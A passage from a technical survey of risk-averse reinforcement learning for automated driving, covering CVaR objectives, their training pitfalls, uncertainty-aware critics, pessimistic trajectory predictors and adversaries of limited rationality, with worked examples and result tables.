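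Risk-averse policies can still do well outside the guarantee. Chow and colleagues tested one in a grid world where a robot crosses a map with 80 obstacles and sometimes slips sideways. They trained policies on an accurate map, then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs on altered maps, the average-case policy failed more than 120 times, while a risk-averse policy with $\alpha=0.11$ failed 5 times. The risk-averse policy's successful routes had only about 4% higher cost. The model assigns zero probability to an obstacle where the map shows clear ground, so the equivalence does not explain this result. The risk-averse policy had learned to keep its distance from obstacles, which also helped when they moved. Whether such caution helps with an unforeseen hazard depends on how similar that hazard is to the foreseen ones.

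### CVaR of the drive and CVaR at each step

Everything so far concerns static CVaR, which applies to the total loss of a drive. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, instead applies at every step to the value of the next state, working backwards from the end.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) illustrates the difference between static and step-by-step CVaR with a two-step process that has two equally likely branches at each step. The four possible runs are equally likely, and the worst two have costs of 4 and 2. Static CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is their average, 3. Step-by-step CVaR assumes the worse branch at both steps, so it is 4. Making the worse branch certain doubles its probability, which uses a factor of 2 from the adversary's budget. The static adversary has only one factor of 2 for the whole run, while the step-by-step adversary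 gets a new one at each step.

Step-by-step CVaR thus corresponds to a rectangular uncertainty set. Chow and colleagues and Rigter both warn that it can be very conservative. At the same $\alpha$ it usually is the more cautious of the two, but there are exceptions. Suppose half of all drives meet a queue that always costs 4, and the other half meet a junction where a car pulls out a quarter of the time, with a loss of 10. At $\alpha=0.5$:

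- Step-by-step CVaR is 5. The junction alone has a CVaR of 5, the queue has 4, and the worse half of drives are those that reach the junction.
- Static CVaR is 5.5. The worst half of drives contains all the crashes at the junction (12.5% of drives) and 37.5% in the queue.

The static adversary does better here by making the junction half as likely. This doubles its remaining budget from 2 to 4, enough to make the crash certain whenever the junction occurs.

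The choice between the two should depend on the kind of error the designer expects. If the model may be wrong by a factor of 2 at each of ten steps, step-by-step CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$ covers exactly those errors. Static CVaR with $\alpha\approx0.001$ covers them too, but it also guards against a single error of a factor of 1,000, so it is at least as cautious. If the designer fears one large error, such as badly underestimating the chance that a driver runs a red light, static CVaR is the better fit.

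Step-by-step CVaR is also harder to interpret, because it depends on when the uncertainty is resolved as well as on the final result. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with identical distributions of total reward. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their step-by-step values are 0.33 and 0.36. A regulator who wants to know how bad the worst 1% of drives are needs the static CVaR.

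In return, the step-by-step version has a Bellman equation, the recursion on which reinforcement learning relies. Static CVaR has no such equation in the traffic state alone, because whether a drive ends up in the worst 1% depends partly on losses it has already suffered. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, under fairly general assumptions the only risk measures that depend just on the distribution of the total loss and also work recursively belong to the entropic family, which weights losses exponentially. Of these, only the plain average and the absolute worst case are also coherent, meaning they can be written as a worst expected loss over a set of distributions. CVaR is coherent but is neither of these, so a designer has to add something to the state to train on its static form.

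### A popular shortcut that fails

Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level, $\alpha$, to the state. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by $\xi$, its remaining budget corresponds to a new risk level of $\alpha\xi$ in that state. Their dynamic programme stores a value and picks the best action for each combination of state and risk level. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid. Many later methods adopted the idea.

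Hau and colleagues showed that the programme can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher is better and CVaR averages the worst outcomes. A process begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the policy can choose a safe action, which gives 0, or a risky one, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

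The safe policy ends with 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so its CVaR is 0. The gambling policy's worst half consists of the −50 outcomes (20% of all cases) and some of the 10s (another 30% of all cases), so its CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the programme returns 4.

The error arises because the programme lets the policy pick its action in state 1 after the adversary has decided how much weight to put there. If the adversary puts all its weight on state 1, it uses its whole budget, the risk level there rises to 1, and the policy gambles for an average of 40. To avoid this, the adversary puts only 60% of its weight on state 1, where both actions are then worth 0, and the other 40% on state 2. The result is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real policy cannot react this way, because there is no adversary on the road whose choice it could observe. It has one rule for state 1,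 and if that rule is to play safe, the worst half of its outcomes are all worth 0.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to inconsistent risk levels. In the same kind of example, the programme's policy plays safe in state 1 only if the risk level there is at most 0.5, but the true worst case requires that level to be 1. They also prove that the programme's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR of reward. Any error therefore makes a policy look safer than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a driving system.

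The programme's other attraction was that a single policy, with the risk level as an input, would be optimal for every starting $\alpha$. Godbout and Durand rule this out as well, using a three-action version of the example. The best action in state 1 is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, yet the tracked level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

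Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition is correct for measuring the CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, and the flaw does not affect Chow and colleagues' equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary. But Hau and colleagues list several methods that inherit the flaw and name a 2019 motion planner for automated vehicles among the affected applications.

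### Tracking losses instead of risk levels

An older approach avoids the problem by returning to the minimisation formula. For a fixed threshold $w$, the policy only has to minimise $\mathbb{E}[(Z-w)^+]$, the average amount by which a drive's loss exceeds $w$. This is an expected value, so ordinary methods apply once the state includes how much of the allowance $w$ remains. The designer solves the problem for a range of thresholds and keeps the best solution. Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that this method finds the optimal policy.

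Their version is awkward to learn from because the policy gets no feedback until the drive ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also has a mathematical defect. With no reward along the way, each update just multiplies the estimate of future value by the discount factor $\gamma$, so any bounded estimate shrinks towards zero in every state, whatever the policy does. The method converges to the right answer only from a narrow class of unbounded starting estimates, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

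Muni and colleagues fix both problems by charging the policy for each overrun when it happens. Let $z$ be the remaining allowance and $z_-$ the overrun, which is zero while $z$ is positive and $-z$ otherwise. A step with reward $r$ changes the allowance to $(z+r)/\gamma$, and the new Bellman operator is

$$[\bar T v](s,z)=\max_a\Big\{z_- -(z+r)_- +\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[v\Big(s',\tfrac{z+r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

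The first two terms are the new reward, which is negative when the step increases the overrun. Without discounting, a drive with an allowance of 10 and losses of 4, 8 and 3 receives penalties of 0, 2 and 3. These total 5, the amount by which the total loss of 15 exceeds the allowance. The objective is therefore unchanged, and only the timing of the feedback differs. Each application of the operator multiplies the gap between any two bounded estimates by at most $\gamma$, and repeated updates converge to the correct value from any bounded start.

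One run produces values for every starting allowance, from which the designer can look up the best allowance for any $\alpha$. This does not contradict Godbout and Durand's impossibility result, which concerns policies that track the risk level.

A computer has to round the allowance to a grid, and the worst-case error in CVaR is the grid spacing times $\gamma/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$. Rare hazards call for a small $\alpha$, so keeping this error low requires a very fine grid. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.001$, a worst-case error below 1 requires a spacing of about 0.00001.

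Muni and colleagues tested the method on a robot crossing a small grid world with craters, using 5,000 allowance values. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters, and a version that learned from trial and error mostly matched one that knew the true probabilities. Both versions stored their values in tables, which is impossible for a car's observations in traffic. The operator would also work with a neural network, but Muni and colleagues leave that to future work.

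## Training a driving policy on tail risk

To train a neural network on tail risk, a designer has to estimate the tail from a limited number of simulated drives and improve the policy against that estimate. The loop has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of returns. The designer can run a batch of complete drives, train a critic (a network that predicts how the rest of the drive will go after a given action), or predict several futures for a planned path and score each one.
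2. Average the worst fraction $\alpha$ of that distribution, which gives its CVaR.
3. Update the policy to raise the average.
4. Check the estimated tail against fresh drives, then repeat.

### What a critic can represent

An ordinary critic predicts the expected return, while a quantile critic predicts several quantiles of the return, such as the value that 10% of drives fall below. The training loss for that quantile is 0.9 times the shortfall when the actual return is below the estimate, and 0.1 times the excess when it is above. The average loss is lowest when 10% of returns lie below the estimate. CVaR is then roughly the mean of the lowest quantiles.

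The number of quantiles limits how rare a hazard the critic can represent. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at the 1.6% level. In the cut-in example, mild and hard cut-ins together make up 1.1% of encounters, so a perfectly trained critic would put all 32 quantiles at a loss of 0 for maintaining speed and at 1 for easing off. The policy would maintain speed at every $\alpha$, although easing off has the lower true CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$. The critic would need more than 500 quantiles for one of them to reflect the hard cut-in. A categorical critic, which assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of returns, can represent a one-in-a-thousand crash as a small probability at the bottom of its range.

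Using a critic also changes what the policy optimises. A policy that maximises the CVaR of the remaining return in each state ignores losses it has already suffered, so it may not maximise CVaR over the whole drive. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) accept this compromise in *RACER* because it lets them use an algorithm that learns from relatively little driving.

### Four drives out of 400

Working with complete drives avoids that compromise but wastes most of the data. For a batch of $N$ drives, the standard update follows the gradient

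$$\nabla_\theta \hat J_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[R_i\le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\,|\,s_{i,t})$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of drive $i$, $\hat q_\alpha$ is the threshold return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch from the rest, and $w_i$ is a weight, equal to 1 in the simplest version. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ discards every drive above the threshold. The update makes the actions in the remaining drives less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the threshold. At $\alpha=0.01$ and a batch size of $N=400$, only four drives contribute to the update.

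The worst drives, which determine the CVaR estimate, may not contain the hazard either. In the cut-in example, two-thirds of batches of 400 encounters have no hard cut-in. These batches contain about four mild ones, so at $\alpha=0.05$ the estimated CVaR of maintaining speed is 4 × 5/20 = 1. This is the same as for easing off, but the true CVaR of maintaining speed is 3.0.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a further problem early in training, which they call blindness to success. In their example maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts one point, up to 32. A short path passes a zone that has a guard 20% of the time, and the guard takes away 32 points on average. A longer path avoids the guard. The short path has the better average score, but the long path has the better CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$.

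Standard CVaR training found neither. At one stage its agent took the long path in up to half the drives of a batch, but those drives went too well to be among the worst 5%, so the update did not use them. The agent learned to avoid the guard by never reaching the goal, which gave it a constant score of −32. Once the worst drives all have the same return, $R_i-\hat q_\alpha$ is zero for each, the gradient vanishes and learning stops. A driving policy could get stuck in the same way if standing still always gave the same poor return.

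Random variation between batches rarely ends the deadlock. If a fraction $\beta>\alpha$ of drives share the worst return, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates, each using a batch of $N$ drives, is at most $n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.25$, $N=400$ and a million updates, this bound is less than one in ten million. Larger batches give a more accurate estimate of the threshold, which lowers the bound further.

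Quantile critics did no better in the maze. One that trained and acted on CVaR also scored −32 on every measure.

### Oversampling danger and tightening α

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes to the standard method. The first is to start with $\alpha=1$, the plain average, and lower it steadily to its target over the first 80% of training, so the policy also learns from good drives early on.

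The second method makes dangerous conditions more common. After each batch, a sampler shifts the simulator's settings towards those that occurred in the worst drives. It uses the new settings for 80% of the next batch and the original ones for the rest, so that a change in which conditions are dangerous can be detected. Each drive's weight $w_i$ is the probability of its conditions under the original settings divided by their probability under the new ones. With exact weights, oversampling gives the policy more practice in dangerous conditions without changing the objective.

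Greenberg and colleagues restrict CeSoR's weights to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable, which makes the weights inexact. Suppose a leading car brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 choices, and the sampler raises this to 0.05. A drive with one hard brake should have a weight of about 0.1, but the restriction raises it to 0.2, so training treats hard braking as more common than it is.

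This may explain a result from the maze. When $\alpha$ was lowered gradually without oversampling, the agent took the short path. With oversampling but no gradual start, it failed to learn from its successes. Only the combination found the long path, averaging 2 with a CVaR of −7, while average-case training averaged 4 with a CVaR of −63. Greenberg and colleagues attribute this to the sampler, which they say keeps the agent cautious while $\alpha$ is still large. Exact weights would cancel that effect on average, so some of the caution probably comes from the restriction.

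Their Driving Game is closer to traffic. The ego vehicle follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, as closely as it can without colliding, and sees the leader's movements 0.7 seconds late. Every 1.5 seconds the leader drives straight, accelerates, slows, changes lane or brakes hard, and the probability of hard braking is again 0.002. About 3.9% of drives therefore include a hard brake, or 16 in a batch of 400. They trained each policy on 500 such batches, with $\alpha=0.01$.

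CeSoR's loss over the worst 1% of test drives was 28% lower than the other methods'. Its policy kept a greater distance, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare crashes that occurred under the average-case policy. Standard CVaR training did worse than average-case training even on CVaR, the measure it is meant to improve.

A hazard that occurs in 3.9% of drives appears in nearly every batch. One that occurred once in 100,000 drives would appear in about one batch in 250. Oversampling can make such rare hazards appear as often as common ones, but only if the simulator's adjustable settings can produce them.

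### Chance and lack of knowledge

A car may crash because of a chance event that no amount of data would have made predictable, or because its policy never learned what happens in the situation it meets. Researchers call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric and in the second epistemic. A quantile critic is meant to measure the spread of outcomes due to chance. To measure epistemic uncertainty, designers usually train several critics and check how much their estimates differ.

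The policy has to leave room for a neighbouring car's hard cut-in, because more data will not make the cut-in less likely. More data does reduce disagreement between critics, so in a simulator the policy should visit unfamiliar situations until their estimates converge, while on a real road the disagreement is a reason to slow down.

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, combined an adversary with a risk term of the epistemic kind. Their system, RARARL, has ten value estimates $Q^1,\dots,Q^{10}$ and chooses actions by

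$$\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q^k(s,a)\big]$$

Each estimate is an expected return, so the variance measures how much the estimates of the average differ, not how widely the outcomes vary. In the cut-in example, ten well-trained estimates would all give an expected loss of 0.15 for maintaining speed, so the variance would be zero and the policy would maintain speed whatever the value of $\lambda$.

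Unusually, the adversary controls the ego vehicle itself rather than other traffic. It takes full control for one step after every ten of the policy's, and it adds the variance where the policy subtracts it, so it steers toward unfamiliar situations. Pan and colleagues introduced the adversary only after 550,000 steps on a simulated racetrack, because a policy that faced it from the start never earned any reward.

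The table gives their best average catastrophe score per drive. A score of zero means no damaged or stuck car.

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble only | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

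In tests against the adversary, the risk term greatly improved policies that had trained with an adversary but had almost no effect on those that had trained with random actions. At test time, the policies dropped the risk term and chose actions by their average value, so the term must have helped by changing the experience collected during training, including by sending the adversary to places where the estimates disagreed.

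RACER, from 2024, covers both kinds of uncertainty by pooling the predictions of several categorical critics before computing the CVaR. If one of five critics gives a manoeuvre a 50% chance of a rollover with a loss of 100, and the other four give it no chance, the pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a rollover and a CVaR of 100 at $\alpha=0.1$. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give only 20. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling is never less cautious than averaging. In one simulated rollover they examined, only one critic had predicted the danger.

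RACER trains a one-tenth-scale car to drive off-road on real ground, where a crash during training damages the vehicle. It therefore starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the pooled CVaR allows. The car had two failures during training, neither above 2 metres per second, and reached an average speed of 3.32 metres per second. With a conventional method, it had four failures, two of them above 2 metres per second, and reached an average speed of 2.92 metres per second.

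The simulated comparison is stronger evidence because it averages five training runs. On flat ground, RACER rolled over 69 times during training, compared with 287 times for the conventional method, and still ended up faster. It rolled over 122 times without its treatment of epistemic uncertainty and 108 times without the adaptive speed limit.

None of these tests involved other traffic. The speed limit also relies on slow driving being safe, which may not be true on a motorway. Stachowicz and Levine say they aim to reduce failures, not to provide the safety constraint that a full-sized car would need.

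### Tail risk with a safety filter

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) applies these ideas to simulated junctions without traffic lights. Its system, RUDC, trains five quantile critics with 32 quantiles each and maximises the average of their CVaRs at $\alpha=0.25$. Disagreement among the critics affects a separate safety filter rather than lowering this objective as it would in RACER. The filter replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that keeps the car from closing too quickly on another vehicle or the road edge.

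The filter's strictness depends on a total uncertainty $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}_n\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_n)\big]+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathrm{Var}\big[Z_n\,|\,Z_n\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z_n)\big]$$

and $Z_n$ is critic $n$'s distribution of returns. The first term is disagreement about the tail, and the second is the average spread within it. The filter relaxes while $\sigma$ is below its usual 95th percentile and tightens above that, twice as steeply beyond the 97.5th.

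Adding the two terms makes sense while the car is moving, because it cannot collect more data before it has to act. But spread within the tail is an odd measure of danger, because if every critic expected the worst quarter of outcomes to be the same crash, both terms would be zero and the filter would be least restrictive.

Li and colleagues tested RUDC in ordinary traffic with random destinations and in denser traffic with unprotected left turns. Violations are collisions and breaches of traffic rules. A car counts as frozen if it runs out of time without making enough progress. All figures are percentages of drives.

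| Policy | Ordinary: violations | Ordinary: frozen | Dense: violations | Dense: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 21.1 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 3.3 |
| Conventional with an ensemble | 15.2 | 5.9 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| RUDC without the filter | 10.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 1.2 |
| Filter of fixed strictness | 4.6 | 86.2 | 3.4 | 88.1 |
| Full RUDC | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The third row is the most relevant to training. Without any filter, RUDC had about a third fewer violations than the conventional ensemble in ordinary traffic and almost half as many in dense traffic, and it froze less often. The tail objective probably accounts for much of the improvement, although the critics also differ. Adding the filter roughly halved the remaining violations.

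These results do not carry over to rare hazards. The conventional policy had a violation in about a fifth of its ordinary drives, so violations made up most of the worst quarter of outcomes. Crashes on real roads are far rarer, and $\alpha=0.25$ only guards against underestimating their probability by up to a factor of four. In the cut-in example, maintaining speed has a CVaR of 0.6 at that level and easing off has a CVaR of 1.08, so the policy would not ease off even with perfect estimates. A smaller $\alpha$ would guard against larger underestimates, but when Li and colleagues varied it between 0.1 and 1, very low values made the car treat ordinary situations as dangerous and freeze.

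In one reported drive, three crashed cars blocked the junction, a situation that was rare in training. Uncertainty rose sharply as the ego vehicle approached, and the filter made the vehicle brake and creep past. The filter uses the measured positions of obstacles, so it can react to a blocked road even if the critics assign that event no probability.

### Sampling futures instead of drives

Some systems estimate tail risk by predicting what other road users might do next. These estimates also rely on small samples, since a planner has time to compute only a few predictions and may miss a rare dangerous one.

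*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022), from the Toyota Research Institute, accounts for risk in the predictor instead of the planner. It trains a second, pessimistic predictor so that a plan's average cost under the new forecasts equals its CVaR under the original ones. Among the predictors that achieve this, training favours the one closest to the original in KL divergence. This predictor is a learned version of the adversary in CVaR's dual form, and an ordinary planner that minimises average cost can use it unchanged.

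Nishimura and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, either slowly or quickly, with equal probability. In the scene they illustrate, the car would hit a slow pedestrian, and with CVaR set to the worst 5%, the pessimistic predictor forecasts mostly slow crossings. They then made the pedestrians 25% slower than in training and measured a cost that rises as a collision gets closer.

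| Predictor and planner | 64 predictions | 1 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, average-cost planner | 0.44 | – |
| Ordinary predictor, CVaR planner | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pessimistic predictor, average-cost planner | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With a single prediction, the CVaR planner has no tail to average, so it is no more cautious than an average-cost planner. The pessimistic predictor does not have this problem. Its lead over the CVaR planner is 0.12 with one prediction but only 0.03 with 64, so its main benefit is letting the planner work with far fewer predictions. A designer could in principle also use such a predictor to generate training traffic, but Nishimura and colleagues did not test this.

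On recorded Waymo traffic, the pessimistic predictor's risk estimates were almost unbiased down to the worst 5% but too low at the extreme end. Nishimura and colleagues warn that the method may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophic events.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, presented a larger system of this type in November 2026. It starts from an existing planner, DrivoR, which proposes 64 paths from camera images. RiSE-Drive predicts how each path would turn out in four possible futures, summarises the results as ten quantiles, and picks the path with the highest value of

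$$\hat\mu-0.5\,(\hat\mu-\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2})-0.1\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the quantiles and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the four futures. At $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR is the average of the two lowest quantiles.

RiSE-Drive scored higher than DrivoR on three driving benchmarks: 94.2 versus 93.1 on NAVSIM-v1, 51.3 versus 48.3 on the hard part of NAVSIM-v2, and 39.5 versus 35.7 on HUGSIM, where the planner's actions change its later inputs. On HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, RiSE-Drive scored 39.2 and DrivoR scored 32.5.

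Little of this improvement comes from risk-sensitive ranking. Zhao and colleagues added their components one at a time to a simplified DrivoR that scored 91.9 and 45.6 on the two NAVSIM tests. The earlier components, including the prediction of outcome distributions, raised the scores to 93.9 and 50.6, and the ranking rule then added 0.3 and 0.7 points. Better prediction of consequences mattered much more than the choice of risk measure, at least on these benchmarks. With four futures per path, a one-in-a-thousand hazard can affect the ranking only if the network has learned to use one of the four to represent it.

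### Are the learned tails real?

Every critic-based method above relies on the learned distribution resembling the true one. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested whether it does for three standard algorithms, using 33 training runs on simplified versions of three Atari games.

Prasad looked for states in which the critic predicted a risk trade-off between its two best actions. He measured the trade-off as the Wasserstein distance between the actions' predicted return distributions minus the difference between their means. It is zero when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, so that any sensible attitude to risk would favor the same action. In the cut-in example, maintaining speed and easing off have a real trade-off of 0.24. For 49 states in each run, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies 2,000 times per action and compared the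 actual returns with the critic's predictions.

The replays refuted 40–95% of the strongest claims (the top 2% of each critic's own ranking), depending on the algorithm and game. For the algorithm with the most runs, they refuted 79% overall. Randomly shuffling the claims among the audited states gave 81%, so the critics were no better than chance at matching their strongest claims to the right states. The games contained almost no real trade-offs of the size claimed, so the critics' errors were more often nonexistent risks than exaggerated ones.

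To check that the test could detect real risk, Prasad built a ten-step corridor with a choice at each step between a fixed reward and a fifty-fifty gamble with the same average reward. The audit confirmed 97% of the claims there, and the rest came from steps with nothing at stake. The critics chose the safer action almost every time.

Like the corridor, traffic contains real trade-offs between actions. But the corridor's gambles were frequent and their size was visible in advance, while a hard cut-in is rare and may come without warning. Neither result necessarily applies to driving.

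The audit is evidence against treating a critic's tail as a measure of crash risk, whether to control a safety filter or to argue that a car is safe. Prasad found that ensembles, risk-sensitive training and recalibration did not repair the estimates. Following the critics' CVaR estimates in the states with the strongest warnings produced results that ranged from helpful to significantly worse than chance. CVaR training may still be useful, because a policy can improve even if its critic's tail is wrong, and RUDC's lower violation rate without the filter suggests that this kind of training can help.

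### Repeating the check in a driving simulator

The same audit would work in a driving simulator that can save and restore its complete state. The designer lets the trained policy drive, saves many moments, and records the tail that the critic predicts for its two best actions at each moment. The simulator then runs each action thousands of times from every saved moment, with the policy driving afterwards.

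Prasad's first attempts went wrong partly because copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every replay had the same future and all the claimed risk looked false. Each restart needs a fresh random seed. A new seed doesn't fix the problem in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, because the other cars always do what they did in the recording. There, the audit needs traffic drawn from a behaviour model.

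The other mistake was to ignore sampling noise. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and with 200 replays the apparent trade-off between them averaged 0.07 and sometimes exceeded 0.22. Two-thirds of the claims had passed a fixed threshold of 0.05, all of them noise. To correct for this, Prasad split the replays of a single action in half and measured the gap between the halves, which a real trade-off has to exceed.

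In driving, a saved state can include intentions that the policy could not observe, such as a neighbouring driver's plan to cut in. Replaying only that state would make the outcome look more certain than it was given the policy's observations. The designer should instead sample the neighbour's intention afresh for each replay, according to its probability given those observations.

Rare hazards also need many more replays. In 2,000 replays of the cut-in encounter, a hard cut-in would occur twice on average, and about 13% of such sets would contain none. Estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes around 100,000 replays, or oversampling hard cut-ins with weights, as in CeSoR. The cut-in encounter could serve as the control task, since its probabilities and losses are known.

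Even a careful audit compares the critic only with the simulator, so if the simulator never generates a car stopped across the lane, a critic that assigns this event zero probability will pass the audit.

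## Limiting the adversary's rationality

A minimax adversary always chooses the most harmful action available. A designer can keep the adversary's goal but make it pursue that goal imperfectly. The adversary can favour harmful actions without always choosing the worst, act only some of the time, or misjudge risk as people do.

### Quantal response

Quantal response is a model of limited rationality in which better actions are chosen more often but not always. For an adversary that wants to lower the ego vehicle's return, its usual (logit) form is

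$$\nu(b\,|\,s)=\frac{e^{-Q(s,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{b'}e^{-Q(s,b')/\tau}}$$

Here $Q(s,b)$ is the ego vehicle's expected return if the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the adversary becomes nearly certain to pick the most harmful action, and as $\tau$ grows, its choice becomes closer to random.

In the cut-in example, suppose the ego vehicle maintains speed and $\tau=20$. A loss of 100 gives a weight of $e^5\approx148$, while lane keeping has a weight of 1. The hard cut-in and the stationary car each get 49.6% of the probability, and the two milder behaviours share the remaining 0.8%.

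The formula does not account for how common each behaviour is. Even a completely random adversary would put a stationary car in a quarter of encounters, and hard braking would already be the best reply, with a loss of 10 compared with average losses of 20.5 for easing off and 51.25 for maintaining speed. The result also depends on how the designer lists the behaviours. Splitting lane keeping into a thousand slightly different paths would reduce the probability of each of the two crash behaviours from 49.6% to 11.4%.

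Limited rationality makes this adversary less dangerous because its mistakes are failures to do harm, whereas a neighbour with its own destination does harm by mistake. In the cut-in game, when the ego vehicle eases off, the self-interested neighbour earns 2 for a mild cut-in and 1 for a hard one. A fully rational neighbour always cuts in mildly, and the ego vehicle loses 1. With quantal response at a temperature of 1, the neighbour cuts in hard 24% of the time and the ego vehicle's average loss rises to 5.7.

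### QARL

QARL (Reddi et al., 2023) uses quantal response mainly to make adversarial training easier. It starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and makes it more rational as the policy improves.

QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a probability distribution and, after each round of training, shifts that distribution towards a target distribution with a mean of 0.001. Each shift is limited in size and must not lower the policy's estimated return below a threshold the designer sets. In one task, which used a hopping robot, the temperature fell while the robot was doing well and stopped falling or rose again when it was not. The policy receives the current temperature as an input, so it can adapt to the adversary.

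Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing, none of which involved driving. The table shows average changes relative to training without an adversary. The first column is for tests against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy, and the second is for tests without an adversary but with altered physical conditions, such as mass and friction.

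| Training method | Against a new adversary | Under altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating loop of Pinto and colleagues | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Adversary's strength raised gradually | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The middle row is the most informative comparison. It uses the same automatic schedule but raises the adversary's maximum force instead of its rationality. In these tasks, training against a strong but erratic adversary produced better policies than training against a weak but precise one.

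QARL's schedule ends with an almost fully rational adversary, so its final objective is the ordinary minimax one. In the cut-in example, that objective would still favor a car that brakes hard in every encounter. Limiting the adversary's rationality helps training reach that policy and is not meant to model traffic.

### Acting only some of the time

The adversary can also be fully rational but rarely in control. With probability $\varepsilon$ it chooses the neighbour's behaviour, and otherwise the behaviour model does. The ego vehicle's loss is then

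$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_p[L]+\varepsilon\max_x L(x)$$

This objective is a weighted average of the average-case and minimax objectives. In the cut-in example, easing off is best when $\varepsilon$ is between about 0.021 and 0.15. The Wasserstein set with all behaviours one unit apart has the same thresholds, because its adversary also moves a fixed amount of probability to the worst row.

Unlike quantal response, this method keeps the behaviour model's frequencies for most encounters. It also covers the stationary car, to which the model gives no probability, provided the designer permits that behaviour. $\varepsilon$ is easy to interpret as the share of encounters in which the neighbour does the worst thing possible. However, when the adversary is in control, it is as extreme as before. A permitted behaviour that is physically possible but never happens counts as much as one that occurs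 every day in a large city.

### Misjudging risk

Real drivers sometimes crash because they thought they would get away with it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, built an adversary on this idea using cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people make decisions under risk. Their adversary wants to drive fast and avoid a crash, but it replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight:

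$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

At $\eta=1$ the weight equals the probability. At $\eta=0.5$, a 90% chance of a crash counts as 59% and a 0.1% chance counts as 3%, so the driver is reckless when a crash is likely and overcautious when a crash is very unlikely.

In Liu and colleagues' test, an automated car changes lanes at 20 metres per second in front of the adversary, which approaches from behind and can only accelerate or brake. They ran 1,600 combinations of speed and distance for each of four adversaries, and sorted the starting conditions into three groups by the kind of crash that would occur there. In a "hesitant" crash, the adversary brakes when it should have overtaken. In a "crazy" crash, it accelerates from far behind with obvious hostility. The rest are "reasonable". The last three columns give the share of tests in each group that ended in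 a crash.

| Adversary | Total crashes | Hesitant | Reasonable | Crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for crashing | 1,392 | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Conservative, no distortion | 168 | 56.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Slight distortion ($\eta=0.9$) | 167 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Strong distortion ($\eta=0.1$) | 323 | 2.7% | 68.6% | 2.5% |

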